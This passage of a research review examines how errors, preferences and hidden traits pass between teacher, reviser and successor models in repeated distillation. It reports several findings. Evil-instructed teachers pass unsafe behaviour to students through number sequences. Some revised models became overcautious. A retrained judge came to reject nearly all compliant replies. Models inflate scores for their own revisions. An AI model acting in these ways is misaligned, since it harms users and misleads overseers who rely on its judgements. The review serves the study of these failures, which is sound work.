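The last row combines three of the paper's coefficients and applies to two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, the models' accuracy affects how often they share wrong answers much more than having the same developer does. Unrelated models share far more wrong answers than expected by chance, and related models share somewhat more than unrelated ones.

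When both models are wrong, some pairs almost always give the same wrong answer, which the averages hide. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time; one was built by adding vision to a text model closely related to the other. The highest figure the paper singles out, 99.87%, is for a Google model and one from the company Writer, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer can't reliably predict the overlap between two models from what their makers have published.

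Goel and colleagues found the same link with capability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that distillation within a company could not explain the result. Mistakes were still more similar among the more capable models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause.

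Their precaution doesn't fully rule out distillation, because developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, where this practice is common, but instruction tuning could also make models more alike in other ways.

### Does similarity reduce what the successor learns?

Goel and colleagues also tested the link from reviser to successor, with a weak-to-strong experiment like that of Burns and colleagues. Four small models supervised three larger ones on 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more on tasks where its initial mistakes differed more from the small model's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy.

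They also trained a copy of each larger model on true labels, to see what it could learn without the small model's help. On questions that this copy got wrong and the small model got right, the larger model trained on the small model's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but the result suggests that a stronger model can gain knowledge that only the weaker one has. On questions that the copy got right and the small model got wrong, the larger model trained on the small model's labels was right 71.9% of the time.

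The small models were weaker only in size. After fine-tuning on true labels, they were 4.1 points more accurate on these tasks than the larger models were before training. A reviser that learned only from the teacher's answers would probably be much less useful on the questions the teacher gets wrong.

### Does a reviser from another model family help?

A developer who worries about shared blind spots might build the reviser on another company's model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets. *False agreement* occurs when both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate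 of false agreement is

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected from the error rates alone, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. Choosing a model from a different family can reduce the second term but not the first, which may increase if that model is less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict in two ways. One was its text output, a yes or a no. The other was a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They built one type of probe from the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and another by logistic regression. The comparison of families uses the probes:

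| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, average-difference probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, average-difference probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families reliably lowered the correlation but barely changed the number of shared errors. One reason is that two of the families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of model matters far more than the choice of family.

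Suppose the correlations in the table's first row applied to the running example. The reviser would repeat about 79 of the teacher's 100 errors if it came from the same family and about 66 if it came from another. The break-even point for filtering by agreement is 75, so switching to a reviser from another family would make the filter useful instead of harmful. But the switch would raise the accuracy of the answers on which the two models agree only from 89.6% to 91.0%, and the teacher's answers are 90% right without any filter.

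Gorbett and colleagues also used the probes to test whether a model's activations might be right where its output is wrong. When they matched how often the text outputs and the average-difference probes accepted a claim, false agreement fell from 13.3% with the outputs to 9.1% with the probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs (0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the outputs).

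### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Since agreement hides shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues looked for evidence of them without using an answer key. Their method pairs claims so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. When two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens, the *consistency floor*, is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement.

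Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while the actual rate of agreement on false claims is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, which looks exactly like a correct verdict. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the verdicts alone.

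With text outputs, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. With probes, it accounted for 5% to 77%. The method works best on models that contradict themselves. If a teacher and reviser have both learned the wrong leap-year rule, they will accept the claim that February 1900 had 29 days and reject the claim that it did not. They contradict neither themselves nor each other, so the floor misses the error.

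Low confidence can reveal some of the errors that the floor misses. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. Of the least confident tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both accepted. The ranking needs no labels, but the probes were trained on labelled data. It also can't reveal errors that both models make with high confidence.

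### Judges that favour their own students

Distillation can pass on a teacher's preferences as well as its skills. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs.

To measure favouritism, take one student's win rate according to its own teacher, *w*<sub>own</sub>, and according to the other student's teacher, *w*<sub>other</sub>. The student's advantage is

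$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar w}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2},$$

and the preference leakage score is the average for the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the score is 20%. Li and colleagues varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the starting pair and Mistral-7B as the student:

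| Relation of the data's writer to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most similar to the loop. A strong model's preferences passed to a distilled student, and then through the student's answers to another model, with little loss. Being descended from a model through training also produced a much higher score than belonging to the same family. However, the distilled student wrote its own answers instead of revising its teacher's.

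Favouritism did not show up with every pair of teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the score was close to zero for both student models that Li and colleagues tried. But the score measures how differently two judges treat the same students, so it would also be near zero if these two teachers had similar preferences.

Mathematics questions produced the least leakage and subjective ones the most, so these scores reflect a reviser's taste in style more than its factual errors. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their teachers.

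Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, suggest why a judge might favour related text without recognising it. They had open models from four families judge one another's answers, but never their own, and found that each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. On average, judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave to other text, and adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A reviser trained on thousands of its teacher's answers should be very familiar with their style, so it may be less likely to object to a draft that is well written in that style but wrong.

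### Judges trained on a teacher's verdicts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this tendency more directly in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts about pairs of answers, with its written reasons, and another on GPT-3.5's verdicts about the same pairs. They then tested both copies on comparisons where another model had written the better answer and GPT-4 had written the worse one, after it was told to include faults such as factual errors.

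The judge trained by GPT-4 chose the better answer 18.2% of the time, and the one trained by GPT-3.5 26.9% of the time. With a different set of training comparisons, the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%. The judge trained by GPT-4 was more accurate on ordinary tests, so general weakness at judging doesn't explain its lower scores here.

Both judges did much worse than a coin toss, so most of their preference for GPT-4's flawed answers comes from something other than GPT-4's teaching, perhaps the answers' polish. Only the difference of six to nine points between them seems to come from the teaching. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which both teachers had reached the same verdict, a difference of five to seven points remained. GPT-4's written reasons therefore passed on a bias that its verdicts alone could not explain. Filtering a teacher's data by its final answers would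 leave this bias in place.

In Liu and colleagues' remedy, as in the loop, a weaker model revises a stronger one's training data. An assistant model, either GPT-3.5 or the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, lists the serious flaws in both answers and then rewrites GPT-4's reasons to account for them. A separate step removes doubtful verdicts. They report that the full procedure reduced the bias while keeping accuracy high on six benchmarks. They chose assistants that did not share GPT-4's preference for its own answers, whereas a reviser distilled from GPT-4 might have learned that preference.

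### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

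According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, through accidental connections in its weights. A student with the same starting weights has the same accidental connections, so training it to produce those numbers also pushes it towards loving owls. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may connect to something else or to nothing.

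To test this, they added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. If the trait passed through meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

Traits that matter more than a preference for an animal can pass to students in the same way. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), students improved at mathematics after training only on number sequences from a teacher trained on school mathematics problems. Students of a teacher instructed to be evil gave unsafe replies to 10.7% of test prompts after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% in the control group. More data also made the transfer more exact.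 The teacher's favourite animal gained more than every alternative for only two of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. Dong and colleagues also found some transfer between different model families, though it was noisier.

Other results suggest the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In its experiments, transfer was strongest when this set was of intermediate size and disappeared when the whole model was trained. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that its strength depended on the trait, the task and the model, and that one model, Ministral, did not show it.

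### Would rewriting remove a hidden trait or renew it?

If the trait is in the teacher's exact choice of words or numbers, rewriting might destroy it. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier work in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the trait. Gisler and colleagues, describing the same paraphrasing result, say the researchers reworded the student's prompts, not the teacher's answers, and that this reduced the transfer.

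Their own experiment shows that a paraphraser can add a trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. After filtering out unfaithful paraphrases, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Its preference for the animal was higher than that of a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The effects for wolves and elephants were between two and three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

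The transfer was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. A dolphin-loving model faithfully paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced transfer through paraphrases with a Llama model and a preference for tigers. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a preference for whales transferred almost completely through summaries of news stories, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

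None of these experiments has a distilled student rewrite its teacher's drafts, so we can only infer what would happen in the loop. A thorough rewrite replaces the teacher's wording with the reviser's. If the reviser started from a different base model, it probably picked up little of any hidden trait from the teacher's answers, and the successor would probably pick up little from the reviser's wording, so rewriting should remove most of the hidden signal. If all three models share a base, as they do in DeepSeek's pipeline, the reviser could acquire the trait in distillation and put it back into the rewrites, and it could also add its own quirks. A reviser that edits lightly would leave much of the teacher's signal in place, whatever its base.

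Sharing a base model therefore has a drawback separate from shared knowledge. If the successor is also the teacher, it already has the teacher's hidden traits, so renewing them might only stop them from fading. However, any quirks the reviser adds would be new to it.

A teacher's more visible traits, such as style, can pass to a student built on a different base model, as GPT-4o's and Gemini's styles did to Mistral in the preference leakage experiments. Rewriting can remove some of these traits. When Li and colleagues had an unrelated model, Qwen3-8B, neutralise the style of the students' answers before judging, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But in a separate test against human judgements, paraphrasing did not reduce a GPT-4 judge's bias towards its students. Their bias score for the judge went from 17.8 to 18.7.

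A rewrite that preserves a text's meaning also preserves its ordinary factual errors, so they don't need a hidden channel to reach the student. It is unknown whether a model could pick up a factual error from text that states the correct answer. The dolphin result shows only that a preference for dolphins can pass through text that insults them.

### How exact is the inheritance?

Students don't copy their teachers perfectly, even under conditions chosen to encourage it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how training on their outputs changed the student's probability of naming each of 30 alternatives. Teacher and student always started from the same model, but in 75.3% of cases another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald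 could make its student more likely to name green, and by a larger margin than for emerald.

The leakage score also fell, from 23.6% to 5.2%, when Li and colleagues trained students on a teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of its written answers. The score was roughly proportional to the share of the training data that came from the teacher, so mixing in other sources should reduce what a reviser inherits.

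Related models also still disagree, and their error correlations within families, 0.36 and 0.42, are well below 1. Across all the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the two probes disagreed on about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes. If the same share held for a reviser, it would dispute 40 of the teacher's 100 errors in the running example. The developer would still have to find those 40 among all the teacher's right answers that the reviser also disputes.

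### Shared errors with other causes

Two models can share a misconception because they learned from the same human writing. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models came from three companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

Part of that figure comes from how the errors are calculated. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found that, before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters had overestimated and underestimated the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, and concluded that the models took on existing human biases. That comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence.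 If a particular error does come from human bias, choosing a reviser that never saw the teacher's answers would not remove the error.

Faulty questions can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 20 questions. Two perfect models would both appear to get those 20 wrong. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which may explain some of the link between capability and similarity. But faulty questions can't explain all shared error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the correlation between average-difference probes was 0.36 on a carefully checked set of simple statements and 0.19 on the dataset with the most doubtful labels.

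To separate distillation from these other causes, a researcher could measure the error consistency between teacher and reviser on the same questions before and after the reviser trains on the teacher's answers. Shared web text and faulty questions would affect both measurements, so an increase would mostly reflect what the reviser learned from the teacher.

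## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds?

The successor can write the next set of drafts, so a developer can run the loop again and again. The simplest case leaves out the training: a single reviser, with a constant fix rate *f* and break rate *b*, keeps revising the same answers. If their accuracy starts at *a*₀, then after *t* rounds it is

$$a_t = a^* + (1-f-b)^t\,(a_0-a^*), \qquad a^*=\frac{f}{f+b}.$$

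The factor 1 − *f* − *b* normally lies between 0 and 1, so the second term shrinks every round and accuracy approaches *a*\* from wherever it started. With a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 5%, two teachers' answers would change as follows:

| Rounds of revision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teacher | 90% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 86.2% | 85.7% |
| Weaker teacher | 50% | 62.5% | 70.6% | 75.9% | 81.6% | 85.7% |

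The reviser lowers the accuracy of the strong teacher's answers and raises that of the weaker teacher's until the two are equal. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* tested the formula on eight models that revised their own answers for five rounds. Rates estimated from a single round predicted the later accuracies well. Llama3-8B's answers reached the same final accuracy whether all or none of them were right at the start.

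### Errors that never get fixed

Constant rates are unrealistic if some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose the reviser shares 40 of the teacher's 100 errors and never fixes them, fixes half of the remaining other errors in each round, and never breaks a right answer. It fixes 30 errors, then 15, then seven or eight, so its fix rate falls from 30% to 21% to 14%. The constant-rate formula predicts that all 1,000 answers will eventually be right, but this reviser never gets more than 960 right.

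If the same reviser also breaks 5% of right answers, the problem is harder to see. It can often later fix the answers it breaks, so its overall fix rate stays between 30% and 34%. Accuracy settles at 87.3%, with about 127 wrong answers. Of these, 87 are a changing group that the reviser keeps breaking and fixing, and the other 40 are the shared errors, which never change.

This may be why *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B over several rounds. Its theory also gives each question its own rates, so each question has its own limit, *f*/(*f* + *b*). If the reviser always gets a question wrong, *f* is zero, so the limit is also zero. For example, even if someone corrected the length of February 1900 to 28 days in the data, a reviser with the wrong leap-year rule would eventually change it back to 29.

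### Damage from repeated rewriting

Counting right answers misses much of the harm rewriting can do to longer texts. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make 20 successive edits to documents from 52 professional fields. The edits came in pairs, with the second meant to undo the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one. A perfect editor would return the original document, so the experiment measures damage without giving the models any errors to fix.

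After 20 edits, three of the strongest models at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was 50%. The errors were few but serious, so someone skimming a sample of the text could miss them. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly.

A developer could not have used the first pair of edits to predict the final damage. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after that pair, but 48.3% and 64.1% at the end. If each had kept losing the same share of the remaining content with every pair, they would have finished at about 41% and 39%. Most revisers make smaller changes than these edits did, so they would probably do less damage per round, but a break rate measured in one round may still be a poor predictor of the rate in the tenth.

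### Model collapse

So far the reviser has worked on the same text without any training. A further problem can arise when each new model trains on text from the last one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes *model collapse* as the decline of generative models as successive generations train on model-made data. It lists three sources of error that build up: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. The output grows more uniform as common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear.

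Finite samples alone can cause models to lose rare methods. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses an unusual but valid method, and the developer draws 1,000 answers to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the method. If the next model learns only from that sample, it and its successors may never use the method.

This assumes that the developer *replaces* the old data in each round. The alternative is to *accumulate* data, keeping the original set and adding each new one to it. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, compare the two using earlier results for a model that fits a bell curve to its data and draws new samples from it. With replacement, the variance of the curve eventually shrinks to zero. With accumulation, the expected variance settles at a fraction

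$$\alpha_n = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

of its original value, where *n* is the number of samples per round. With 100 samples, this is about 98%.

Accumulation keeps old mistakes in the training set even after the reviser corrects them. Suppose the reviser corrects a date in the first round and every later version keeps the correction. After one round, the successor trains on one wrong copy and one right one. After four rounds, one copy in five is still wrong. Replacement removes the wrong copy at once, but it also removes any right answer that the reviser has made wrong.

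### Retraining with a biased verifier

Developers usually filter generated data before training on them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse what happens when the filter has mistaken beliefs of its own. Their model is linear regression, in which an input *x* and an outcome *y* satisfy

$$y = x^\top\theta^* + \xi.$$

Here *θ*\* is the set of true coefficients and *ξ* is random noise with standard deviation *σ*. A first model estimates the coefficients from a small amount of real data. It then generates synthetic outcomes, a *verifier* accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on the accepted outcomes. The process repeats.

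The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, *θ<sub>c</sub>*, and accepts an example if

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c,$$

where *σ<sub>c</sub>* allows for noise. The distance between *θ<sub>c</sub>* and *θ*\* is the verifier's *bias*. The radius *r* sets its *selectivity*, with a smaller radius rejecting more examples. The verifier gives only a yes or a no, and never reveals its estimate.

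In the short term, filtering trades variance for bias. This is easiest to see when there is only one number to estimate, such as an average. Suppose the first estimate comes from *n*₀ real values, so its expected squared error is 1/*n*₀ in units of *σ*². After one round with *n*₁ accepted synthetic values, the error is approximately

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1}+m_1^2+\frac{m_2^2+m_1m_3}{n_0}.$$

The three *m*s describe how the filter would change values drawn from the true distribution. It would shift their average by *m*₁ and multiply their variance by *m*₂, which is always below 1. *m*₃ measures how lopsided the filtered values would be. If the verifier is unbiased, *m*₁ and *m*₃ are zero. In that case, with plenty of synthetic values and *m*₂ = 0.5, the squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value.

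A biased verifier adds *m*₁² to the squared error, and extra synthetic data cannot reduce this term. Suppose *m*₁ is 0.05, *m*₂ is again 0.5 and *m*₃ is negligible. If the first model learned from 100 real values, the squared error falls from 0.010 to 0.005. If it learned from 1,000, the error rises from 0.001 to about 0.003. As with the break-even condition for a single revision, whether the verifier helps depends on how accurate the first model already is.

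### Where repeated filtering leads

Over many rounds, the verifier's estimate replaces what the first model learned from real data. Write *E<sub>k</sub>* for the expected squared distance between the model's estimate after *k* rounds and *θ<sub>c</sub>*. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some constant *ρ* between 0 and 1,

$$E_k \le \rho^{2k}E_0 + \frac{p\sigma^2}{\rho}\left(\frac{\rho^{2k}}{n_0}+\frac{\rho^{2(k-1)}}{n_1}+\dots+\frac{\rho^{2}}{n_{k-1}}\right),$$

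where *p* is the number of coefficients and *n<sub>j</sub>* the number of accepted examples per coefficient in round *j*. The first term shrinks as the rounds go by. The second comes from sampling noise and vanishes if the number of examples keeps growing. The model therefore converges to *θ<sub>c</sub>*, wherever it started and whatever the truth is. Selectivity changes only how quickly it gets there.

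A small calculation shows the two stages. Suppose the true average is 10, individual values have a standard deviation of 1, and a small first sample gives an estimate of 9.2. The verifier accepts values between 9 and 12, so its own estimate is in effect the midpoint, 10.5. With unlimited synthetic data, the estimates are:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 9.20 | 9.86 | 10.16 | 10.31 | 10.40 | 10.50 |
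| Error | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Stopping after the first round gives the best estimate, but a developer who doesn't know the true average can't tell that. In this example, the final estimate is still better than the starting estimate. If the starting estimate had been 9.7, the process would have made it worse.

With a perfectly unbiased verifier, the model keeps improving until it reaches the truth, although this takes more than one round even with unlimited data. If the verifier sets only a lower or only an upper limit, the estimate never settles. For example, if it rejects every value below 9 but none for being too high, the estimate drifts upwards forever. A reviser that removes recklessness but never excessive caution might similarly make a model more cautious with each round, and some of the models trained on Aligner's revisions became overcautious after a single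 round.

### Experiments with digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a small image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their verifier was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the generator trained on the 10% of its own images that the verifier scored as most realistic. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

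With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the generator reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on those images. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly. Verifiers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and the weakest eventually made the generator worse.

Even the strong verifier helped only with qualities it could judge. The generator's FID kept improving, but a second measure, which depends on how well the model can reconstruct unseen digits, improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. The verifier rewarded images that looked real, so it did little to stop the generator from losing unusual ways of writing a digit.

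The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles and then trained on the 12.5% of its summaries that best matched the reference summaries. Its score rose at first and then levelled off. With no filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value, so repeated training on model-made text does not always cause a visible collapse. Because the filter used the reference summaries, this was an open loop with a very good external signal.

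### Does a reviser behave like this verifier?

A reviser changes drafts instead of rejecting them, but if it stays the same from round to round, the destination can be similar. Suppose it moves every answer a fraction *λ* of the way from the teacher's current value, *θ<sub>k</sub>*, to its own value, *c*. If the successor learns the revised answers exactly, then

$$\theta_{k+1}=(1-\lambda)\theta_k+\lambda c.$$

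The distance to *c* shrinks by the same proportion in every round, so the model ends up with the reviser's answer. Light editing slows this down but does not prevent it.

A verifier can only choose among answers the generator already produces, so it has the same limits as a reviser that can only delete. A reviser that rewrites freely can add a right answer that the teacher never gives. It can also add a wrong answer that the teacher would never have given, so a poor reviser is more dangerous than a poor filter.

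Yi and colleagues also assume that the true coefficients lie within the verifier's range of possible values. A blind spot breaks this assumption, because a reviser with the wrong leap-year rule treats the correct answer as an error.

The largest difference is in how much the verifier knows compared with the generator. The strong verifier for the digits had learned from 60,000 images and the generator from 500, whereas a distilled reviser usually knows less than its teacher. The closest match to the loop is therefore a further test where the generator also started with all 60,000 images. Filtering then gave no improvement, as the data processing inequality would suggest, but it prevented the severe decline that occurred without it. A distilled reviser might likewise keep later generations of its teacher from getting much worse without making them better.

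### Losing variety while keeping quality

The regression model cannot show a loss of variety because it re-estimates the coefficients in each round but keeps the amount of noise fixed. Qiao and colleagues let the variance change too. In each round, their filter keeps the samples nearest to a target, such as the centre of a small and unrepresentative set of real data. The average then converges to the target and the variance to zero, even if the developer accumulates all the data. Without the filter, accumulating the data would preserve nearly all the variance.

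The variance falls at least as fast as *t*<sup>−*ψ*</sup>, where *t* is the number of rounds and *ψ* is larger when the filter is stricter. If *ψ* were 0.5, the variance would at least halve each time the number of rounds quadrupled. Most of the loss therefore comes early, and the decline then slows.

They tested this with image generators that had first learned from a full training set. Ten separate parties then held reference images, each with an uneven mixture of classes. In each round, a selection method kept a quarter of the newly generated images, and the next generator trained on a sample from the accumulated pool. The table gives the FID after ten rounds, where lower is better:

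| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Centres of image clusters | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Nearest to the reference average | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the reference's covariance | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Combined references, first version | 71 | 65 | 69 |
| Combined references, second version | 85 | 69 | 75 |

Two established methods did worse than choosing at random on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They did better than random on CelebA, which contains only faces, perhaps because even an uneven set of faces is fairly representative of the rest. The last two rows show Qiao and colleagues' methods, which combine information from all ten parties without sharing their images. When each party held a balanced mixture of classes, the established methods helped too.

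A reviser with one preferred way of writing could reduce variety even faster than a filter. If it moves every answer 10% of the way towards the same template in each round, and the developer replaces the data each time, about 35% of the original spread is left after ten rounds. Each rewrite could be correct and pleasant to read, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the loss of variety.

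### When the reviser changes too

A developer might distil a new reviser from the latest teacher in each round, so that the reviser keeps up. This removes the fixed point. Suppose each new reviser copies its teacher except for a small, consistent difference *s*, so that *c* becomes *θ<sub>k</sub>* + *s*. The earlier equation then becomes

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\lambda s,$$

and the model moves by the same amount in every round without ever arriving. For example, if each reviser makes its teacher's answers 5% longer and the next teacher learns the new length, answers will be 63% longer after ten rounds. In practice something would eventually stop the growth, such as a limit on length, but nothing within the loop pulls the answers back.

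Li and colleagues saw a judge drift in this way. It had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, such as a short reply, and decide whether the reply complied. They trained each version on the previous version's judgements. The judge accepted fewer replies each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies never changed. Its criticisms in any single round looked reasonable. Li and colleagues describe this as an observation from work in progress and give no figures, so it shows that such drift can happen but not how often. If a reviser used a judge like this to decide which drafts needed work, it would rewrite more and more correct answers, and its break rate would rise.

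### Growing confidence in its own revisions

A model can also become a worse judge of its own text without any training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, now old, criticise and revise their own work for up to ten rounds. A model kept a revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. A graduate student scored some of the Yoruba-to-English translations from 0 (perfect) to −25 (worst). The gap between GPT-4's scores and the student's grew from 8.1 points to 14.6, and the gap for Gemini grew from 9.6 to 17.6.

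In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. Over two revisions, the score GPT-4 gave its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, because the revisions changed phrases such as "at this point" but did not fix the main error.

Much of this comes from keeping the version with the highest score. When a model's scores contain errors, this rule favours text whose quality the model overestimates. Xu and colleagues found the same effect when models chose the best of several translations. With LLaMA2-7B, the gap between estimated and actual quality rose from 8.8 points for a single translation to 20.9 for the best of 32. Revised translations became more fluent but no more accurate. Accuracy improved when a separate program that could see the correct translation pointed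 out the errors.

### Hidden preferences over two rounds

A judge can pass on a hidden preference even when it only chooses between texts that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student wrote five sequences of numbers for each prompt, and the judge was instructed to love a particular animal. The researchers measured how much this instruction raised the probability that the judge assigned to each sequence. The sequence with the largest increase became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer.

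They trained one student on these choices and another on the same choices reversed, then asked both to name their favourite animal from a list. In a second round, the trained students wrote new sequences for the same judge. Training used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen sequences or direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the pairs. The figures are the difference between the two students' preference for the judge's animal, on the paper's own scale:

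| Animal | SFT, round 1 | SFT, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The effect strengthened over rounds only with SFT, although the paper's abstract reports the strengthening without that qualification. With DPO, the effect was much larger for two of the animals but weakened in the second round. Even with SFT, the growth for cats came entirely from the student trained on the reversed choices, which moved further away from cats. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the effect would keep growing or level off.

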